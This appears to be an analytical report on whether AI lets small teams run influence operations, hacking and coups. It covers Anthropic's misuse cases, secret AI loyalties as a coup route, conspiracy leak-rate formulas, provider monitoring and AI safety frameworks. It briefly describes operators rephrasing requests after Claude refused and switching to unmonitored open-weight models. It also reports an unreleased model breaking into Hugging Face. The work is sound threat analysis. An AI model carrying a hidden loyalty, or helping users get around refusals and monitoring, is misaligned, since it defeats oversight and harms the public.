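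Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations that used Claude, and AI had clearly taken over much of the work. One account, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, supplied about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A person who rewrote ten articles a day would need about three and a half years to produce that many, and no one writes well in 20 languages. AI therefore reduced both the hours of work and the range of skills that the operation needed from people.

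AI also did the planning and management. People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used it to write manuals, campaign plans and lists of targets. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking coordinator used Claude to draft employment contracts for a radio station, score its journalists' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. AI replaced managers at the station, which still employed journalists.

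Anthropic rated most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | People Anthropic identified | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | One | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| French advertising agency | One account | 8,913 articles on about 70 websites | Two |
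| Election platform for Malaysia | One account, linked to a technology company | About 1,000 fake accounts and a news site | Two |
| Iranian opposition movement | At least four media staff | Fake personas, posts and live conversations | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Campaign linked to UAE officials | One, who also funded a network of influencers | About 300 fake accounts, reports and speeches | Three |
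| Iranian state bodies | Three accounts, plus dozens of activists | Plans and posts in six languages | Three |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | One coordinator, plus a station's staff | Daily broadcasts | Four |

The rating depended little on the number of articles or accounts. The advertising agency produced thousands of articles and got hardly any response from real readers, whereas the Russian coordinator had a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. Anthropic found that content spread furthest when state media carried it. A radio station builds its audience over years on the air, and AI can't create that audience quickly.

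Anthropic's intervention may explain part of the weak results. The company sees content while people are still producing it, and it banned several of the accounts before they could build an audience. The advertising agency's websites were only months old, while the Internet Research Agency spent more than two years building pages and groups that real Americans followed. Some of today's operations might have grown similarly if Anthropic had not intervened.

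Even with hundreds of staff and a large audience, the agency may have changed few minds. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans could have seen its posts. On Twitter, 1% of the users examined in a 2023 study by Eady and colleagues accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts. The most exposed users were already strongly Republican, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

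How much AI shrinks a team depends on the team's goal. In a hypothetical 80-person project, 60 people write posts and the other 20 buy advertisements, run the accounts and recruit real supporters. If AI does all the writing, those 20 can publish as much as all 80 did. But reaching ten times as many readers may take more than 20 people on distribution, however much AI writes.

AI may be starting to help with distribution too. In the Iranian opposition's operation, an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes they didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The agent didn't need to attract an audience because the activist already had one that trusted him. Each conversation would once have taken a person's full attention, so a single operator could now hold many more of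 them. There is no evidence yet on whether such conversations persuade anyone, and each one could expose the operation if a contact phoned the real activist.

### Coups and the power to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants. Any of them could refuse, and this has protected countries even from leaders who already controlled the government. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group could seize power without the people who might have refused.

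The argument also describes three ways that a handful of plotters might get AI systems to obey them. A head of state could order military and government AI systems built to be loyal to the leader instead of the law. A developer or an insider could give AI systems a loyalty that stays hidden until the systems are in use throughout a government. Or a few people at an AI company could keep the most capable systems to themselves and have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else can match.

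Two cases support the claim that refusal matters. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the heads of the army, the KGB and the interior ministry, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite units did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament building but did not stop its members from voting against it. One commander later testified that he had disobeyed an order to drag them out.

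However, the core group in these cases was often small. The Soviet committee had eight members, fewer than an ordinary ransomware crew might have. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. Plotters who capture the main broadcaster and appear to be in control can therefore succeed with few active supporters. A coup needs some people to take part and many more to go along with it, and AI matters mainly for the number who have to go along.

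The argument also depends on AI being able to do the work of the people who might refuse. AI already does some of the desk work. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

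This is a clearer case of a state reducing its staff than any known hacking campaign. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of analysts before or after, and the analysts may have moved to other work. AI may also reduce the need for technical staff. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. Presumably, a lone programmer without the authorities' power over the phone companies could not have put the system to use.

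A government can use surveillance to decide whom to arrest, but it still needs people to make the arrests. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters in Leipzig in October 1989, yet the security forces did not fire on the roughly 70,000 people who marched. To stop depending on people who could refuse orders, a ruler would need machines that can guard buildings, control crowds and fight. Those machines would also need workers to build, fuel and repair them, and those workers could refuse too. Davidson and colleagues are writing about future AI systems, and none of Anthropic's cases shows that a government can yet do without its soldiers.

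An AI system might refuse too. Claude refused when the coordinator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. The coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operators negotiated milder wording after a refusal and carried on building. A user can rephrase a refused request or switch to another model, whereas a soldier who refuses can also persuade others or warn the public. Whoever trains the model can remove its refusals altogether, so AI refusal is a check on a coup only if the plotters don't control the training.

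Critics can also object that courts, journalists, rival politicians and loyal officers could use AI too, to uncover a plot or organise resistance. This works well if everyone has similar systems, but it is much less reassuring if one company or government is far ahead, which is the situation that worries Davidson and colleagues. Another objection is that replacing soldiers and officials would take years and be visible, so a country would have time to set rules. That holds for an army of robots, but a secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because a government could adopt the systems openly and for good reasons without knowing whom they would obey.

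The argument is stronger for people who already hold power than for outsiders. A president or the head of a leading AI company might need fewer accomplices in future, because either could already command the AI systems that replaced those accomplices. Ten people with ordinary AI subscriptions would not control any ministries or military machines. In hacking, by contrast, an outsider can rent nearly everything an attack requires.

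### How much did headcount matter?

Seizing power has depended most on numbers. A plotter's control depends on soldiers obeying, so one brilliant officer can't make up for a thousand who refuse. Influence operations have depended on numbers less. A large office could publish more, in more languages, than a small one, but the extra material didn't guarantee an audience. Headcount mattered least in small biological attacks, where a rich cult with many members failed and, if the FBI was right, one expert succeeded.

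AI has saved the most labour in influence work, because most of that work is writing. In biology, it has mainly helped with desk work, although better advice may now be making novices more capable in the laboratory. It has barely begun to replace the people needed for a coup, apart from some of the analysts who monitor the population.

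## Are small teams harder to detect and identify?

Small teams are harder to discover through their members, but not always harder to discover overall. A team of three has far fewer people who might betray it than a team of 300, and it needs no offices or personnel department. But its attacks still leave traces on the victim's network, and the company that supplies its AI can often see what the team is doing.

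Detecting an operation is different from identifying the people behind it. LAPSUS$ announced its own thefts, so the public knew about the attacks before it knew who the attackers were. Being identified harms some groups more than others. None of the Russian officers charged by US prosecutors has stood trial, whereas a criminal within reach of the police may go to prison. A private team without a state's protection therefore has more reason to stay anonymous.

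### How large groups give themselves away

A large group has to find recruits, and any stranger it approaches may be an informer or may tell others about it. Salaries leave records, and staff need somewhere to work, which is why Mandiant could study a Chinese army unit through its buildings. People also quarrel over pay, promotion and politics. Internal files leaked from both Conti and i-Soon, in Conti's case after it took Russia's side in the war in Ukraine. An arrested member may also inform on the others in return for a lighter sentence.

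A small team avoids most of these problems, but it suffers more if a member talks. An accountant at a large agency may know nothing about its operations, while each member of a team of three probably knows the other two and the whole plan.

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the size of the group. Let q be the chance that one person exposes the group in one year, N the number of people who know the secret and t the number of years. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, then:

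chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

If each of N people has an independent chance q of exposing the secret in any year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is (1 − q)^(N × t). With an illustrative q of 1%, the chance of exposure over five years is about 14% for three people, 78% for 30, and almost 100% for 300.

The formula counts person-years, so a smaller team gains nothing if it takes proportionately longer. Three people working for five years run the same risk as 30 people working for six months. AI reduces the risk during an operation if it cuts the total human work. But the risk continues after the operation, because former members still know who took part. Over those years, the smaller team is at lower risk even if it took longer to do the job.

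### Estimating how often people leak

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used three real secrets to estimate a leak rate, which he needed to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI, which an FBI scientist exposed after six years.

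Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it was exposed, and calculated the leak rate this implied. He counted 30,000 people for PRISM, which gave a rate of about 0.0004% per person per year. Tuskegee gave almost the same rate, but the FBI case, with 500 people, gave about 0.02%. The following table applies these rates to the basic formula.

| People who know | Exposure over five years at 1% | At Grimes's highest rate | At Grimes's lowest rate |
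|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| 30 | 78% | 3.6% | 0.06% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 31% | 0.6% |

At the lowest rate, a group of 300 is so unlikely to leak that cutting it to three would hardly matter. Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit would be about 42 people.

His own equation differs slightly from the basic formula:

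chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − q)^N])

The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a million people would have at most a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. For small groups with low leak rates, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

The leak rates are very uncertain. Grimes chose high headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. His figure for PRISM was the agency's entire staff, and if only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also objected that the sample had only three cases and no groups of 10 or 20 people. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in small teams. Grimes's original equations also contained a calculus error that made the cumulative chance of exposure fall as conspirators died. His *Correction*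 (2016) fixed this without changing his main results, which assumed a group of constant size.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointed out a bias in the other direction. The sample may make leaks look more common than they are, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. A leak may also have little effect. Before Snowden, a telephone company technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, but few people paid attention until Snowden produced documents.

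Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need secrecy only for a while. This applies to much cybercrime. The Cairn user's campaign, for example, lasted about three weeks. Even a group of 300 people with a leak rate of 1% would have only about a 16% chance of exposure in that time. Keeping a team small therefore protects spies who want to stay hidden for years more than it protects thieves who plan to finish in a month.

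### People don't leak independently

The formula assumes that each person decides whether to talk independently of the others. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning the risk doesn't depend on what has already happened. In a real group, unpaid wages can anger everyone at once, and one arrest can lead to several confessions.

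Assuming that members decide independently whether to talk exaggerates the benefit of being small. Suppose, with made-up figures, that nine groups in ten are content and their members never talk, while in the tenth each member has a 10% chance of talking each year. The average chance per member is still 1% a year, but the chance of exposure over five years is now 8% for a group of three and 10% for a group of 300. Size makes little difference here because even a discontented group of three is usually exposed within five years.

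Real groups probably fall somewhere between these two calculations. A large group is more likely to contain someone with a grievance, but it can limit what that person can reveal by telling members only what they need to know. A small group can choose members who trust each other, but that trust can break down.

### Did smaller terrorist groups escape detection?

Terrorism provides a rough test, because researchers have counted failed plots as well as successful ones. The risk-modelling firm RMS estimated in *Success of Terrorist Plots in U.S. is Dependent on Size* (2010) that a three-person plot was twice as likely to be foiled as a one-person plot, and that the chance for ten people was as high as 95%. These figures come from a model and are close to what the basic formula gives. If a lone plotter had a 38% chance of being caught, the formula would give 76% for three people and 99% for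 ten.

In actual US plots, however, larger groups succeeded more often. START, a US research consortium that studies terrorism, examined plots from 1980 to 2015. Its *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) reports that 50% of plots by one person succeeded at least partly, compared with 61% for two or three people and 73% for four or more.

Success takes competence as well as secrecy, though, and START counted a plot as a failure if the bomb didn't work. START suggested that group members can divide up the preparations so that each person attracts less attention, but called this largely conjecture. Police may also find more accomplices when they investigate a successful attack, which would make successful groups look larger.

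The amount of preparation made a bigger difference. Plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 23% for plots with more than ten. This may be partly because police record more of a plot's preparations when they are already watching it. Even so, a small team attempting something complicated may lose some of the protection its size provides.

START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots. The authorities or members of the public at least partly foiled 82% of them, mostly through surveillance and informants. Two-thirds of the plots involved one person, but only 14% were the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and did not meet anyone they took for a fellow believer. About 63% of the lone wolves had some success, but there were fewer than 20 such plots, so a few different outcomes would change that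 percentage noticeably.

Contact with other people may therefore affect the risk of detection more than team size does. Someone plotting alone who looks online for a bomb-maker may find an undercover officer. AI could remove some of the need to look for help, and with it the chance of meeting an informer, but it won't stop people from talking about their beliefs. A 2016 study by RUSI, a British defence research institute, found that 46% of the lone attackers and plotters in its European database had shown outward signs of extremist beliefs or of their intention to act.

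### Sophistication as evidence of a state

Investigators used to treat an intrusion's sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, because few private groups could have paid for the work involved. The Equation group, for example, had learned enough about hard drives made by 12 leading manufacturers to hide its code inside them. Project Sauron, a spying toolkit, used different infrastructure and techniques for each target and went at least five years without public detection, according to the Belfer Center paper.

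The sophistication of an operation was never conclusive evidence of who was behind it. States sometimes use simple tools, and breached companies have reasons to exaggerate the attacker's skill, including protecting their reputation and their insurance claims. AI weakens this evidence further by making advanced tools easier to build. VoidLink at first looked like the work of an advanced group, but one person had probably built it with AI. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

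A hypothetical example shows how much AI could weaken advanced tools as evidence of a state's involvement. Suppose states carry out 10% of the intrusions an investigator sees, and half of those involve advanced custom tools, compared with 1% of other intrusions. An intrusion with such tools then has an 85% chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the share of other intrusions that use equally advanced tools from 1% to 10%, that chance falls to 36%.

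A government that misidentifies an attacker might retaliate against a country for something a lone criminal did, or leave a spying operation to the ordinary police. Investigators still have other evidence, such as the choice of victims, the attackers' language and links to earlier operations. Anthropic connected GTG-20006 to Russian intelligence partly because its targets were of interest to the Russian state. The choice of victims is less helpful in cases of theft, where a state's hackers and ordinary criminals may want the same money.

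### What 832 banned accounts show

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested some of these clues on 832 banned Anthropic accounts that people had used for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the non-profit MITRE. The median account used AI for 16 of these techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier.

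Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user appeared to pose, how much the AI model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a substantial score. A high score therefore means that an account deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeded or that a state was behind it.

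Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques was a good guide to the risk score. Their correlations with risk were 0.28 and 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation in risk. The original score included technical skill, which Guru and colleagues removed before calculating the correlation for skill to avoid comparing skill partly with itself.

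GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group, had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little help. The median number of techniques also stayed at 16 while the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

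The type of technique was more informative. Only 54 accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, since the score includes points for the model's contribution to the harm, and an AI that works inside a victim's network contributes a great deal.

These accounts are a skewed sample of attackers. They include only people whom Anthropic caught using its models and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The data also cover only what people did with Claude, so a skilled hacker who did the hardest work by hand might appear to have used few techniques.

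Selection can even weaken a real relationship. If Anthropic tended to notice accounts because the user was obviously skilled or the harm obviously serious, unskilled users who do little harm would rarely appear in the data. Skill and harm would then look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. Guru and colleagues also counted accounts rather than people, so we can't tell from their results whether small and large teams now look alike. The results do show that an investigator can't infer a large staff from a long list of techniques.

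### Mistakes that nobody catches

A small crew may have nobody responsible for keeping its work secret. Several of the known lone attackers left files where outsiders could find them, though more careful ones may have escaped notice. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate using the name frkoo revealed the address of a server used to prepare attacks and several access codes for messaging accounts. frkoo also uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network. A larger group might have had a specialist to catch such errors, but the Conti and i-Soon leaks show that a large staff doesn't guarantee good security.

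When AI agents replace specialists, investigators have fewer people to question but may have more documents to find. Human colleagues can agree on a plan without writing it down, while AI agents work from written instructions and often produce plans, logs and progress reports. Check Point Research found VoidLink's files unusually revealing because the AI had documented the project so thoroughly, often with dates and times.

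AI also lets a small team do more, and every action gives someone a chance to notice it. If one person's agents try 1,200 websites, any of those sites might keep a record of the attempt. A team that uses AI to do the same amount of hacking with fewer people becomes harder to find through its members and no easier to find through its activity. If it uses AI to attack a hundred times as many targets, the extra traces may outweigh the advantage of having fewer people. Those traces are usually a problem for spies, though they may not be for thieves who work quickly.

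### What AI companies can see

A team that relies on a commercial AI model sends its plans, code and questions to the company that runs the model, so that company may see an operation before anyone else can. Anthropic notes that a social media site usually discovers an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI company can see people choosing targets and writing the material. After the launch, the AI company can no longer see what happens to the content.

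The formula can include this new risk. Let r be the chance that the AI company discovers the operation in a given year:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t) × (1 − r)^t

If each member has a 1% chance per year of exposing the operation (q), and the AI company has a 20% chance per year of detecting it (r, a made-up figure), a team of three would have a 72% chance of exposure over five years. That is almost as high as the 78% for 30 people without AI. If r were only 2%, the team's risk would be 22%. A small team's secrecy could therefore depend more on how well AI companies monitor their services than on its members' loyalty.

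Nobody outside the companies can calculate r, because the number of attackers they miss is unknown. Monitoring is also difficult because security professionals make many of the same requests as criminals. Anthropic blocks some activities automatically on its most capable models and has a verification programme for defenders who need to do riskier work. Companies sometimes need outside help, as when Anthropic found the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers already investigating it.

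Discovering an account doesn't always reveal its owner. Anthropic worked out that two of the Changsha operators were students, and it traced the network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency. In other cases it published only an operator's language, alias or likely country. Banning an account interrupts an operation, but the people behind it can move to another service unless the police can find them. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies where appropriate, which gives the police a better chance of finding them.

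Stolen accounts make attackers harder to identify because their activity appears under the legitimate owner's name. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one benefit criminals get from stolen credentials. Anthropic can still see the requests, so it may detect the attack without learning who is responsible. The owner may also notice unexpected use and close the account.

Buying access from an unofficial reseller can hide a customer too, but it brings in another party who might expose the operation. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A hacker who bought such a service to avoid one company's monitoring would have let criminals see the operation.

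Open-weight models weaken providers' monitoring the most. An attacker who runs one on their own computers sends nothing to its developer, so the developer can't spot the operation or ban the user. Investigators then have to rely on evidence from victims, payments, rented servers and people who talk. If the team of three in the example used only such a model, r would be zero, and its chance of exposure by its members would return to 14%.

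## How should threat models change if capable attackers can be few?

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, with what abilities and aims, which defenders use to decide what to protect against. Many organisations leave expert attackers out of theirs. Their reasons amount to this argument:

1. Sophisticated operations need large organisations.
2. Such organisations are few, and governments can watch and deter them.
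3. They have more valuable targets than an ordinary company.
4. An ordinary company therefore doesn't need to plan for a sophisticated operation.

AI has mainly weakened the claim that sophisticated operations need large organisations. One person using AI agents broke into more than 100 websites in three weeks. But no small team is known to have used AI to stay hidden in a well-defended network for many months, and operations that depend on spies, visits to guarded buildings or access built up over decades still need an organisation.

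Large organisations are no longer the only capable attackers, though they are still few and governments can still watch them. Small teams aren't necessarily harder to deter, since few have a state to protect them from arrest. But the police have to find them first, and the use of advanced tools in an attack is no longer good evidence of who is responsible.

Skilled attackers still prefer valuable targets, but their scarcity protects ordinary companies less as each team becomes able to attack more of them. An ordinary company can still ignore armed break-ins and hardware implants, but it can no longer assume that skilled attackers won't try to get in over the internet.

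### Security levels based on the attacker

RAND's 2024 report built the old argument into a standard for protecting AI models. The standard has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can probably stop operations at the matching level on RAND's scale of attackers. For example, SL3 should stop criminal groups comparable to ten experienced professionals, and SL4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups.

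The requirements become much more demanding from one level to the next. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, defenders have to assume the attacker already has some unexpected access, so they need two independent layers of security. SL4 adds isolated storage for the model's files, along with hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

RAND starts each protection against a particular attack route at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for feasibility on that route. Reconstructing an AI model from its answers, for instance, scored 1 for a team of ten and 2 for a state-backed group, so protections aimed only at that route would start at SL4. If AI raised the smaller team's score to 2, those protections would move down to SL3, and every organisation that wanted to stop criminal groups would need them.

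RAND's OC scale can accommodate small teams, but a defender would be wrong to assume that every OC4 attacker is a state and will therefore attack only what states want. RAND's scores also date from 2024, and RAND expected the feasibility of some attack routes to change substantially.

### Would company safety frameworks catch a small expert team?

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to RAND's levels and recommends industry-wide security roughly equivalent to SL4 once AI passes certain thresholds. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current on 2 December 2026.

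The policy has one threshold for AI that helps novices and another for AI that helps experts. The first covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Once AI reaches this threshold, developers should be able to argue that individuals and "relatively small teams" won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second covers AI that lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

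Both thresholds are about missing skills, so a model that let four experts do the work of 40 would cross neither if the four already had all the necessary knowledge. A further threshold covers labour savings, but only from AI that can replace, or dramatically speed up, large teams of top researchers. A model could considerably shrink hacking teams long before it reached this point, and for now Anthropic assesses the threshold only for research on AI itself.

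OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as High for hacking if it can build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody directing each step.

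| Threshold | Who gets the help | Would it catch a small team of expert hackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training | No |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | No |
| Anthropic: automated research | Anyone, including states | Only if AI also transforms the work of large research teams |
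| OpenAI: High, hacking | Anyone | Yes, if the model meaningfully helps with stealthy intrusions |
| OpenAI: Critical, hacking | Anyone | Yes, but only once the model needs little guidance |

OpenAI's High threshold is the most likely to catch such a team, because it doesn't depend on who the user is. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework's wording for requiring a model to "automate" hacking work, when AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can automate their work. OpenAI's later explanation partly addresses this by counting meaningful help as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers both AI that makes attacks easier to start and AI that makes them more damaging.

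AI Lab Watch raised a similar problem with OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which leaves unclear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. For hacking, a company could make its threshold more precise by stating team sizes. For example, a model could meet the threshold if it lets five experts complete an operation that would take 50 without it.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, though *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The policy is about catastrophes, such as the destabilisation of global systems. If a small team robbed hundreds of companies, that would probably not count as one, however much AI had helped.

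OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, after Astra approached the Critical level and another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Whatever the replacement contains, it can't restrict attackers who use another developer's open-weight model.

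### A formula for the risk

Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, used a formula that can compare different kinds of attackers:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They applied it to nine scenarios, first without useful AI and then with the best AI of October 2025:

| Attacker | Target | Method | Estimated risk with AI |
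|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or data | Deceptive emails | Higher |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Businesses with money or data | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| OC3 | Businesses with money or data | Flooding systems with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Small businesses | Ransomware and data theft | Higher |
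| OC3 | Large businesses | Ransomware and data theft | Lower |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC5 | Government and defence bodies | Espionage | Lower |

The increase was largest for deceptive emails, at the bottom of the scale. But the estimates didn't rise or fall steadily with the attacker's level.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers invited took part. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for every factor, then revised these estimates after discussing them with the others. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

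In the scenario that both the humans and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times what the AI expected. The results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate AI's effect.

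The two falls in risk are especially doubtful. The simulated experts suggested that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the no-AI baseline, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI's usefulness. Since espionage was the only OC5 scenario, the study provides little evidence on whether AI helps the most capable attackers. The exact numbers are too uncertain to base decisions on, but Murray and colleagues think the comparisons could help defenders set priorities.

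More recent cases also cast doubt on the study's finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in risk. The study found this because its simulated experts expected the police and a shortage of infrastructure to hold attackers back, but the Cairn user tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks.

The method is also poorly suited to new kinds of attacker. It multiplies how often each kind of attack happened before AI by the uplift from AI, so if an attack never happened before, the result is zero however large the uplift. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium plant, but the same problem applies to four people attempting what only a state agency used to do. Without past cases, someone has to estimate how many such teams will appear.

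### More novices or more expert teams?

The formula can still show what the answer depends on. In this invented example, 1,000 novices and ten expert teams each make ten attempts a year. Novices succeed 1% of the time, and each break-in causes $20,000 of harm on average. Expert teams succeed 20% of the time, and each break-in causes $2 million on average. These averages include a small chance of a billion-dollar disaster, one in a million for a novice's break-in and one in 1,000 for an expert team's.

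AI could then add 9,000 novices or five expert teams:

| Group | Break-ins a year | Expected harm a year | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 novices | 100 | $2 million | 0.01% |
| Original 10 expert teams | 20 | $40 million | 2.0% |
| 9,000 more novices | 900 | $18 million | 0.09% |
| 5 more expert teams | 10 | $20 million | 1.0% |

The two additions cause almost the same expected harm, but the five expert teams are 11 times as likely to cause a disaster. One expert team does as much expected harm as 2,000 novices, and it is as likely to cause a disaster as 20,000 novices. The answer therefore depends on how many novices AI adds for each new expert team:

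- With fewer than 2,000, the expert teams dominate both expected harm and the worst case.
- Between 2,000 and 20,000, the novices dominate expected harm, but the expert teams dominate the worst case.
- With more than 20,000, the novices dominate both.

AI will also change what each attacker can do. If agents let every attacker make ten times as many attempts, the comparison between experts and novices stays the same. If only novices make ten times as many, it takes 200 of them to match one expert team's expected harm and 2,000 to match its chance of causing a disaster. Reliable agents could make novices the larger danger on both measures, because a novice whose agent does expert work has an expert's chance of success.

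The number of expert teams can grow without any new experts. If each of the ten teams had ten members and AI lets four people do the same work, the same 100 people could form 25 teams. Expected harm from experts would then rise from $40 million to $100 million. Expected harm would rise just as much if the ten teams stayed together and each made 25 attempts instead of ten.

The worst case may differ, however, because each of the 25 teams has its own leader. If each team has a 2% chance of being willing to attack something the others would avoid, such as a hospital, the chance that at least one is willing rises from 18% with ten teams to 40% with 25. A large group also contains more people who might object to such an attack or report it.

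A small shop and a national power company should draw different conclusions from the same numbers. The shop's main concern is expected harm, so a large increase in novice attackers may matter most to it. The power company has to prevent rare disasters, so it should worry about a few new expert teams even if they hardly change the expected harm.

### What defenders should change

Defenders should rate attackers by capability (what they could do) and intent (why they would choose a given target), and consider group size separately. Size still affects how many operations a group can run and how likely its members are to expose it, but it predicts the quality of a single attack less well than it used to.

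Small groups can have different aims from states. A regional political party may hold nothing that a foreign intelligence agency wants, but the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report targeted parties and think tanks for political reasons. Such a party's threat model should include anyone with a motive who could rent or download a capable agent.

**Threat models should account for many expert-level attempts.** RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, but a company may face many. If an expert attempt has a 2% chance of success, one attempt a year is a tolerable risk for many companies. Fifty independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one break-in. To bring the yearly risk back to 2%, the company would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.04%.

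Real attempts aren't fully independent. In Yu and colleagues' test, nearly all the testers who got inside with AI used the same entry point. If many attackers use similar agents, defenders could stop most of them by closing one route, but a single missed flaw could let them all in.

Several intrusions at once can also overwhelm the people who respond to them. A team that can investigate two serious incidents at a time can handle one a month, but not ten in the same week. Many companies would call an outside firm, but if attackers are using the same flaw everywhere, that firm's other clients will need help too. Defenders therefore need ways to contain an intrusion before anyone has time to investigate it, such as automatically disconnecting an affected machine. They can also reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, which is RAND's main theme at SL3.

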